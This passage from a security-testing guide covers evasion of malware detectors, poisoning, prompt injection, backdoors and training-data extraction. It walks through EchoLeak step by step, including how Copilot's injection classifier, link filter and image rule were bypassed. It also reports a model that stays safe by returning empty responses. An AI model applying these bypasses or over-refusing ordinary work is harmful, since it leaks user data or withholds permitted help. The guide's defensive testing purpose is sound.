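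The table shows the share of detected malware that each attacker got the models to classify as benign. DeepDrebin is a neural network from 2017. DeepSets and MalSets are designs by Herzog and colleagues, and only MalSets is monotonic.

| Attacker | What the attacker uses | DeepDrebin | DeepSets | MalSets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | Nothing about the detector | 49.5% | 46.9% | 0% |
| Informed random | The features it reads | 76.8% | 54.1% | 0% |
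| AdvDroidZero | Features and scores | 30.2% | 31.7% | 0% |
| EvadeDroid | Features and scores | 99.4% | 71.0% | 0% |
| White-box | The whole model | 100.0% | 96.5% | 0% |

Half of the malware that DeepDrebin had detected evaded it after an attacker who knew nothing about the model added harmless code at random. AdvDroidZero, an attack tool with access to the model's scores, did worse than these random additions, while EvadeDroid, with the same access, nearly always succeeded. A detector that resists one attack tool may therefore fail against another that needs no more access.

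MalSets processes each feature separately, keeps the highest value in each of 200 channels, and adds up those maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but can't lower one, so it can't lower the total. This guarantee covers only additions. The experiment used precomputed effects of each code fragment on the features instead of rebuilding and running every app.

Herzog and colleagues reported accuracy as F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision with the share of malware caught. With no attacker present, DeepSets scored 48.1 and MalSets 38.4. Older designs lost more accuracy. DeepDrebin, for example, fell from 37.5 to 13.1 when the researchers forced all its weights to be non-negative. The loss is greatest where a harmless app has every feature of a piece of malware plus some others, because a monotonic detector can't flag the malware without also flagging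 the app. The researchers reported that this applied to 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it could use any feature, as MalSets does.

Gimenez and colleagues found that the choice of features mattered more than monotonicity for Windows malware detectors. They ran eight black-box attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files that a detector had correctly identified. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, resisted every attack on 75% of the files when they used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. A monotonic version did no better, at 73.5%, because EMBER includes histograms.

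They then switched to 40 features that they had chosen because an attacker would find them hard to reduce. The ordinary trees now resisted attack on 99% of files and the monotonic ones on 100%. But the area under the ROC curve (AUC), roughly the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, was only 76.2% for the monotonic trees, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary ones. A team that needs a guarantee might accept the lower AUC, but the ordinary trees look like the better choice for most.

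Attackers can also target a component that does not itself detect malware. Gmail uses Magika, a model that identifies file types, to help send attachments to the right specialist scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes attempts to make Magika misidentify files so that, for instance, a malicious PDF would go to a scanner for Windows programs. Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail was running the same version, so this was a white-box attack on a live system.

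Researchers changed only bytes that a file doesn't need, such as comments, so that it would still open and work. By changing 13 bytes per file, they caused Magika to misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they also sent one altered malicious PDF between their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise and had removed its extension, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often.

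Keeping the parameters secret gave only limited protection. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a single substitute model and transferred the result, changing 10 bytes worked 35% of the time, against about 90% with direct access. Training more substitutes raised the success rate again. Their eventual defence scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of a standard encryption algorithm. Against this defence, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time, though an attacker who obtained the key could still succeed. Google has put the defended model into Gmail.

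### Retraining on attacked samples

Adversarial training is the most common remedy. Developers generate evasive inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data. OWASP's *Threats through use*, a chapter of an earlier version of the AI Exchange guide, warns that adversarial training takes a lot of resources and may not work against new attack methods.

Training detection models on evasive examples has had mixed results. Gimenez and colleagues added 1,033 such examples to the training data, and their models then withstood about 95% of attacks and separated malware from harmless files as well as before. Nasr and colleagues had worse results with Magika. Training it against 10-byte changes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training had covered still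 succeeded almost every time. The two groups used different models, features and attacks, so a result for one product is weak evidence about another.

Herzog and colleagues tested retraining against a white-box attacker who modified every malicious app from January 2022 onward. The modified apps entered the pool from which analysts chose 400 a month to label.

| Detector | Evasion before retraining on attacks | Evasion after | F1, no attacker | F1, attacked and retrained |
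|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 100.0% | 55.4% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| DRMD | 100.0% | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| DeepSets | 96.5% | 24.5% | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| MalSets (monotonic) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The evasion columns count only malware that a detector would have flagged unmodified, so a detector that misses more unmodified malware can look more robust than it is. F1 also counts the malware missed unmodified, and it reverses the order of the last two rows. DeepSets scored nearly 10 points higher than MalSets with no attacker, but slightly lower when every malicious app had been altered to evade detection. The better choice for a company depends on how much of the malware it faces has been deliberately altered, which few companies know.

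Retraining also relies on analysts seeing the right samples. They labelled the apps that the detector was least sure about. In another test, the attacker kept modifying each app until the detector was confident that it was harmless, which kept the app out of the analysts' queue. The F1 score for DeepSets then fell from 36.7 to 30.3.

### Poisoning through feedback and shared samples

Unlike evasion, which leaves the model unchanged, poisoning changes what the model learns. Researchers first demonstrated poisoning in security. NIST traces it to attacks on systems that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008, and lists later attacks on classifiers for malware, malicious PDFs and Android apps. Attackers can poison detectors because detectors need fresh data. In the general architecture that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe, developers keep fine-tuning a model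 on data from live operation, some of which comes from attackers.

The company's filter learns from a button with which employees report wrong verdicts. Suppose it updates after every report, using the standard rule for logistic regression with a step size of 0.1:

change in each weight = 0.1 × (label − score) × feature

A phisher who controls one employee's account sends that account a message with all three suspicious features, then reports it as harmless (label 0). The filter had scored the message 0.85, so the three weights and the constant each fall by about 0.085. An identical message now scores 0.796, below the threshold of 0.8, so the filter delivers it to everyone. A real filter would learn from large batches in which one false report has little effect, so the phisher would need many reports or many accounts. Reporting genuine mail as phishing has the opposite effect, raising the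 scores of similar messages.

Shared malware samples give attackers a less direct way to poison a detector. Developers often take both files and labels from services that anyone can upload to. Herzog and colleagues, for example, counted an app as malware if at least two scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, had flagged it. An attacker could upload harmless files padded with code typical of malware. If the scanners judged them harmless, a detector trained on the results would learn to give that code less weight. If at least two scanners flagged them, the detector might instead learn to flag the harmless software. Herzog and colleagues note that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning, because it guarantees how the score responds to an input but not that the weights are right.

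In clean-label poisoning, the attacker contributes samples that someone else labels, so a reviewer who checks only whether each label is correct can miss the attack. Useful precautions for the filter include holding reports until someone has reviewed them and limiting how much one account can contribute. The analyst can test these precautions by retraining a copy of the filter with a small batch of false reports and comparing its verdicts with the original's on mail that wasn't in the reports.

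### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that research on these attacks has drifted away from practice. They say that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given sophisticated ones low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients.

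In slides from a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues also describe about 9,000 pages from July 2022 that a working detector of phishing websites could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old tricks. They also looked at a 2021 contest to evade an anti-phishing model with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so a query count leaves out much of the human time an attack takes.

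*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection models, arguing that outsiders can't see their gradients and usually can't query them. Features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't set each one freely. Blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, are more realistic.

Several famous cases are weaker evidence of a threat than they seem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, and found that some were academic demonstrations without malice. In the Cylance case, too, security researchers found and reported the flaw.

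However, this evidence can miss successful attacks. The detector had doubts about all 9,000 pages, so they would not have included a page that it confidently judged harmless. An incident database likewise depends on somebody noticing the attack and working out how it was done. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

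The Gmail study is the best counterexample, although its attackers were also researchers. Disguising malware by hand takes a lot of work, but because Magika's parameters are public, they could use a gradient attack that changed only a few bytes. The argument is therefore weakest where a product uses a published model or leaks enough scores for someone to copy its model.

Apruzzese and colleagues are arguing about method, and a detector can still be easy to evade without gradients. In tests by Herzog and colleagues, blind random additions evaded the non-monotonic detectors 62.3% of the time on average, compared with 96.4% for the white-box attack. A tester with limited time should start with the crude attacks and add gradient-based ones when an attacker could plausibly obtain the model or a good copy.

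### A test procedure

For the company's phishing filter, a test could run as follows. The figures are again invented.

1. Choose the attacker's access. An outsider can send mail and may learn from a reply that a message arrived, so the test begins with black-box access. If the vendor has published the model, or if scores appear in headers, the testers add a transfer or white-box attack. They also set a limit on queries, because OWASP recommends restricting how often one user can query a model, and a test without a limit would miss the benefit of that control.

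2. Decide what the altered input must still do. For malware, testers run the original and altered files in an isolated environment and compare what they do. For email, colleagues who haven't seen the original read the new version and say what it asks for and whether they would believe it. The testers discard any message that fails, even if it fooled the filter.

3. Measure. From 500 phishing emails kept out of training, the filter blocks 400. The testers alter those 400, starting with blind changes, and the filter now blocks 300. The attack success rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%, and detection has fallen from 80% to 60%. The report should give both figures, along with the queries and working hours that the attack took. For models the team can run itself, free tools such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can automate some attacks, though the testers still have to check that the results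 work.

4. Retrain on some of the altered emails, with correct labels, and keep the rest for testing.

5. Measure again with a new attack on the retrained filter. Replaying the old emails would mainly show whether the filter had memorised them. The testers also rerun the unaltered phishing and a large set of harmless mail. Suppose the new attack succeeds on 40 of 400 emails instead of 100, but the filter now blocks 150 of 50,000 harmless messages where it used to block 50. The company then has to decide whether the extra protection is worth losing three times as much genuine mail.

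## Testing how an attacker can instruct a generative system

A phisher who evades the company's filter makes it score an email wrongly, but the same phisher can also try to change the mail assistant's task. For example, a clerk might ask the assistant to summarize an email in which the phisher has written an instruction to include a copy of the supplier's contract in the reply. Prompt injection is possible because the LLM receives the clerk's request and the phisher's instruction in one sequence of tokens.

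Developers try to separate the system prompt from the user's message by marking the boundary with special tokens and training chat models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are tokens like any others, and a priority learned from examples can fail on wording unlike those examples. By contrast, an operating system denies a program access to a file by checking a permission, and nothing written in the file can change the result.

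### Direct and indirect injection

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, covers direct and indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, someone else plants instructions in content that the system reads while working for the user.

An employee who gets the mail assistant to write a fake invoice is making a direct attack. The employee already has an account, and mainly gains what the developer meant to withhold, such as forbidden help or the text of the system prompt. An indirect attacker needs no account. A phisher emails a clerk an instruction meant for the assistant, and when the clerk uses the assistant as usual, it follows that instruction with the clerk's access to company files. Anyone can email the clerk, so indirect injection is the first thing to test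 here.

The instructions can arrive by several routes:

- Email. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of hidden text that tells an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes without knowing who uses an agent.
- Web pages. An agent that browses may read text that a person wouldn't see, because it matches the background or sits in a part of the page that browsers don't display.
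- Code repositories. A coding agent reads comments, documentation and bug reports, some of which strangers can write, and it can often run commands.
- Images. Many models can read words in a picture. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots takes in whatever is on the screen, including advertisements and chat windows.
- Stored memory. Suppose an email gets the assistant to save a note that a supplier's new bank account is genuine. The note will return in later sessions, even after the clerk has deleted the email, so a tester has to open a new session to find the problem.

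### Why SQL injection has a structural fix

Security teams have dealt with a similar weakness before. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and badly written ones paste a visitor's text straight into the query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a search box can then make the database run it. Programmers solve this with parameterised queries, where the program sends the database a query with a gap and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. The database then won't run the text as a command, whatever it contains.

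Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published it in December 2025. A database processes instructions and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. An LLM only predicts the next token. In one of the article's examples, a recruiter's system tells an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The system's instructions and the hidden line are both text that affects the LLM's prediction.

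Researchers are trying to detect injection attempts, train models to favour genuine instructions, and mark outside text as data. David C accepts that some of these methods make attacks harder, but sees all of them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He is most sceptical of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

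David C prefers to treat the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program. If they can't fix an LLM, they have to limit what it can do once an injection succeeds, and a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may need to do the job without an LLM.

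This argument is about guarantees, so it holds even if an injection fails 999 times out of 1,000. A monotonic malware detector comes with a proof that certain changes can never lower its score. An LLM that reads free text has no comparable guarantee, so an assessor has to rely on measured success rates, which can change with each new model or attack.

Companies are now adding generative AI to most kinds of application, and David C. also warns that they could face a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection if they don't design for prompt injection from the start. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. Defaults improved after a decade of breaches.

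### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending one email. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack's steps, most of which had to defeat a particular safeguard.

The attack began with an email that had no attachment or malware. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, so the researchers phrased theirs as a request to the human recipient. The classifier, a detection model, missed them, and the instructions reached the generative model. The researchers also wrote in the email that no answer should mention it, which hid the source from the employee.

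The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and files and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The attacker had no access to Copilot and needed none, because Copilot could read whatever the employee could. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive details.

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers still needed a way to get the data out. They got the model to write a web address containing the stolen details, so that any request for the address would deliver them to the attacker's server. Microsoft's software removed external links from answers, but it missed one of the formats in which a link can be written. A user would have had to click a link, so the researchers used an image, which the application fetches automatically to display it. A browser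 rule blocked images from unapproved domains, so they routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch other addresses on demand.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, which closes a route that EchoLeak used. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. This comes closer to fixing the underlying weakness, but it makes the assistant less useful to someone like a clerk who needs summaries of mail from suppliers.

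*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. In both records, the attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", though an earlier Copilot flaw comes close. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, as characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Because that attack needed a click, the safest claim about what EchoLeak added is that it didn't need one.

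In a later case, ShadowLeak, the stolen data did not even pass through the user's computer. The attack affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so a company's own browser and device logs might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the issue in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

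In EchoLeak, the leak would not have been automatic if the classifier, the link filter or the browser rule had worked. For each attempt, a tester should therefore record whether the system retrieves the attacker's message, whether the model follows it, and whether any data can leave. If the model follows the message and only a link filter prevents the leak, the assistant passes the test, but it could fail if the filter misses a single link format.

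### Injection success rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to attack AI agents through prompt injection. It has turned the results into a benchmark with help from AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for its model Claude Fable 5.1 on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan had selected the attacks because they tended to work on several models. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools, and operating a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

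Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reported an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks from the same competitions, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI tested with safeguards on, while Anthropic used its general misuse classifiers but no protection specific to injection.

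Fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. Gray Swan trained a strong version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. Anthropic considers this test easier for the attacker than real conditions, since real attackers rarely know the exact set-up they face and repeated attempts risk detection.

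The table adds results from earlier in the year, which VentureBeat took from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In cells with two figures, the first is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen (February) | 1 | 17.8% | – |
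| Opus 4.6, operating a screen (February) | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | – |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | – | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, operating a screen, Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
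| Fable 5.1, browsing, fixed attacks | 10 per scenario | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Attacks succeeded more often in the coding tests than in the benchmark for the same model, and much of the difference comes from a product decision. When a classifier suspects that a request involves cyberattacks, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. That happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger coding test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful injection, though these may have contained weaker attacks, since the classifier had not diverted them. An analyst needs to know which model answers a request, and the product name may not show this.

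A model's results can also change when the test changes. The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The September figure for the same model was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Both companies have since released newer models. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card, and OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) a few days later, on 17 November. An assessor should look up the figures for the exact version in use.

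### Why one attempt and many attempts give different rates

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5 on the September benchmark, p was 0.4%, which gives 5.8% for 15 attempts. The measured rate was 4.8%, so independence is a fair approximation there. It fails badly for Opus 4.6. With p at 17.8%, the formula reaches 79% after only eight attempts and practically 100% after 200, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. Some scenarios evidently gave way easily, while others resisted everything the attacker tried. (The later screen test had 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is what 11 out of 14 would give.)

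Extra attempts help an attacker because sampling is random, so an email that fails once may work when sent again. The attacker can also try different wordings and use any feedback to learn which ones come close. David C therefore recommends that companies watch for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack.

An attacker who emails people with mail assistants gets one attempt per inbox. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email read by 1,000 assistants would succeed once on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. They probably wouldn't be, because the same words would reach the same model each time, so the actual result could easily be no successes or several dozen.

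Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. In the browsing test, no attack got past the full set of safeguards in 1,100 attempts. A standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n after zero successes in n independent trials, which is 0.3% here. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 110 trials and the limit is closer to 3%. The attacks were also developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they weren't tailored to the one under test.

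The Decoder also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In the stronger coding test, 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without injection safeguards and 18.21% succeeded with them. Browser injection may be close to solved for known attacks in one company's product, while a determined attacker can still succeed elsewhere.

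### Running the test on the mail assistant

The figures in this procedure are invented, like the others for the company.

1. Choose harmless goals with a visible result. The testers put a fake contract containing a unique code on the shared drive, then write emails that try to get the code into a draft, a summary or a web address. They count a success only when the code appears where it shouldn't.

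2. Deliver the emails the way an attacker would. Pasting text directly into the model's input skips the filter, the search step and any cleaning of outside content. The testers also cover attachments, images and, in a new session, memory.

3. Repeat and adapt. The team writes 20 scenarios and makes 50 attempts at each, rewording the email after failures. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all in four scenarios. The report should give both rates, 3% of attempts and 20% of scenarios, since the first says little about what a persistent attacker could achieve.

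4. Run the same attempts with safeguards on and off, and record which model answered. If a supplier won't allow the safeguards to be turned off, the report should say so.

5. Check ordinary mail. A model can resist injection by answering less often. In tests by the security vendor Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned almost the same safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An assistant that returns nothing when it meets suspicious text is safe from that text, but a phisher could use the same behaviour to stop a clerk from getting a summary of the morning's mail.

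### Poisoning a model through public text

Injection affects the sessions that include the attacker's text, whereas poisoning changes the model itself. An attacker can poison an LLM by publishing something on the web and waiting for a developer to collect it as training data.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. The datasets are lists of web addresses, and the attacker could have bought expired domains that some of the addresses pointed to. An attacker can also poison text from Wikipedia, which reaches many training sets through periodic snapshots, by making an edit just before a snapshot so that it is recorded before a volunteer reverses it.

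An experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that bigger training sets are not harder to poison. Researchers had often implied the opposite by describing poisoning in percentages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, and was meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

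About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents did not work reliably. Poisoning fine-tuning data produced a similar pattern.

It is less clear what this means for the models companies buy. The largest commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Planting a subtler behaviour, such as writing flawed code, might take more documents. Developers also filter their data and train the model further after the first stage, though this may not remove the damage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, and three of their four attacks still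 had a measurable effect after later training.

The company can't inspect its supplier's training text or find a backdoor by trying every possible phrase. It has more control over the small dataset used to fine-tune its embedding model, where a few hundred bad documents would also be easier to find. A file planted on the shared drive enters the assistant's input through retrieval without changing any parameters. Deleting the file and refreshing the search index therefore keeps it out of future inputs, unless the assistant has already copied its contents into memory.

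### How one cheap request becomes expensive

The filter does about the same amount of computation for every message, but a short request to an LLM can lead to a long answer that takes a lot of computation. Reasoning models use even more because they write intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before the part that the user reads.

Suppose the company pays $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An ordinary summary with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs $0.009. If a phisher adds a puzzle to the email, at no extra expense, and it leads the model to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the company's cost rises to about $0.21, or 23 times as much.

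In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that places decoy problems in content that reasoning models retrieve to answer a question. The models still answered correctly, so a user would have seen nothing wrong with the answers, but they took up to 46 times as long. A safety filter might not flag the decoys either, because a logic puzzle is not harmful text.

Agents can run up costs faster because many of them send the whole history back to the model at every step. If the first input has L tokens and each step adds t more, the total number of input tokens over k steps is

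kL + t × k(k − 1)/2

With L = 5,000 and t = 2,000, one step costs one cent at the same prices. If an attacker drew an agent into a 50-step loop, the agent would process 2.7 million input tokens at a cost of $5.40. Suppliers often charge less for repeated text, which would reduce the cost, but the number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps. Testers should measure tokens, steps and time per request, and check that the application enforces a limit on each. A limit on requests per user would not stop this attack, because the clerk has made only one request.

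### The same email as evidence and as instruction

The phisher who posed as a supplier now adds a request to the email that any summary describe the new bank account as confirmed by telephone. The company's filter still scores the message 0.21 and delivers it. A filter that analyzes the wording more closely might flag the request, so the phisher writes it in the language of an accounts department, much as the EchoLeak researchers worded their instructions as if for a human reader.

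The filter can use any word as evidence, so the phisher wants the new paragraph to look unremarkable to the filter. But the paragraph also has to be forceful enough to change the assistant's summary. These aims can conflict, because a blunt command is more likely to raise the filter's score, while a mild one may not affect the LLM.

Testing the two systems separately would miss this conflict. Suppose the testers write 200 such emails. The filter delivers 120 (60%). When the testers paste all 200 directly into the assistant's input, it follows the instructions in 16 (8%). Multiplying the rates suggests that 4.8% of the emails would pass the filter and then work on the assistant. But most of the 16 are blunt commands that the filter blocks, so only five emails (2.5%) do both. In those five cases, the clerk opens a summary that describes the phisher's account as confirmed by telephone.

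## Finding what data each system can expose

A phisher who can change the assistant's summaries may also want information, such as which invoices are due and who approves payments. To find out what could leak, an analyst checks everywhere each system holds or passes on data: training data, model parameters, live inputs, retrieved documents, memory, logs and outputs. Most of the confidential material is in the training archive and scored mail for the filter, and in the searchable files for the assistant.

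### Membership inference against a detection model

The filter's training archive contains real company email, and the simplest way to steal it is to copy it from the developers' storage. An outsider who can only submit messages can still try membership inference, which tests whether the archive contained a particular email. The attacker must already have that email and learns just one fact about it, but that fact can still be revealing. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that a person has the disease.

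Training lowers the model's loss on the archive, so the model is often more confident about emails in the archive than about similar new ones. But confidence alone is a poor guide, because a crude lottery scam gets a high score from almost any filter. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which allows for how easy each example is:

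1. The attacker collects similar data and trains many imitations of the target, known as shadow models. Half have the email in their training data and half don't.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker records p, its confidence in the email's correct label, and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out the values near 1 and makes them roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the email and another to those trained without it.
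4. The attacker submits the email to the real filter, calculates φ, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve. A ratio above a chosen threshold counts as a member.

Suppose φ averages 2.0 for shadow models trained with a certain phishing email and 1.0 for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The company's filter scores the email 0.90, so φ is 2.2. That result is about 16 times as likely if the email was in the archive as if it was not.

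Researchers used to judge membership inference attacks by average accuracy, which doesn't show whether an attacker can be sure that anyone's data was used in training. Carlini and colleagues proposed measuring how many members of the training set an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members. By that measure, their attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many errors if members are rare. Suppose an attacker holds one email from each of 10,000 people, and 1,000 of the emails are in the archive. With a true-positive rate (TPR) of 10% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, the attacker names 100 people correctly and 9 wrongly, for a precision of 92%. If π is the share of members,

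precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With only 100 members among the 10,000, the same attack would name 10 people correctly and about 10 wrongly.

Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on models that classify small photographs, using 256 shadow models. They compared an ordinary model with one trained using methods to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), such as randomly altering the images. Another version started from a model other developers had already trained on a larger collection. The last column applies each measured rate to the example of 10,000 people.

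| Training method | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | Accuracy on new images | Precision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 71.0 | 93.6% | 92% |
| Measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 1.9 | 94.1% | 75% |
| The same, from a pretrained model | 0.5% | 1.4 | 97.0% | 37% |

Privacy and accuracy improved together here. These results also overstate the attacker's success, because the attacker set the threshold using the target's own training data. When Jebreel and Sánchez set it using shadow models instead, an attack on the second model with an intended FPR of 0.001% had an actual FPR averaging 0.033%. The images it flagged also varied a lot from run to run.

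The analyst can use the ratio of losses as an easy check, because it rose and fell with LiRA's success. If the filter's average loss on new mail is close to its loss on the archive, the attack will probably reveal little. Unlike a large neural network, the invented filter has almost no capacity to memorise individual emails, because it has only three weights and a constant.

Kiribuchi and colleagues list six attacks on training data, including membership inference. Two others let an attacker infer a missing detail in someone's record, or a property of the whole archive, such as the share that came from the legal department. The remaining three reconstruct or extract the data itself.

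### Text and images that generative models memorise

An LLM can output part of its training data if it has learned the passage well enough to predict each token. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the model will produce the whole passage 61% of the time. At 90% per token, that falls to 0.5%. Researchers usually take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it outputs the other 50 exactly.

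In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and each came from a single document. Larger models leaked more. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported using $200 worth of queries to extract over 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT, including personal information about dozens of people.

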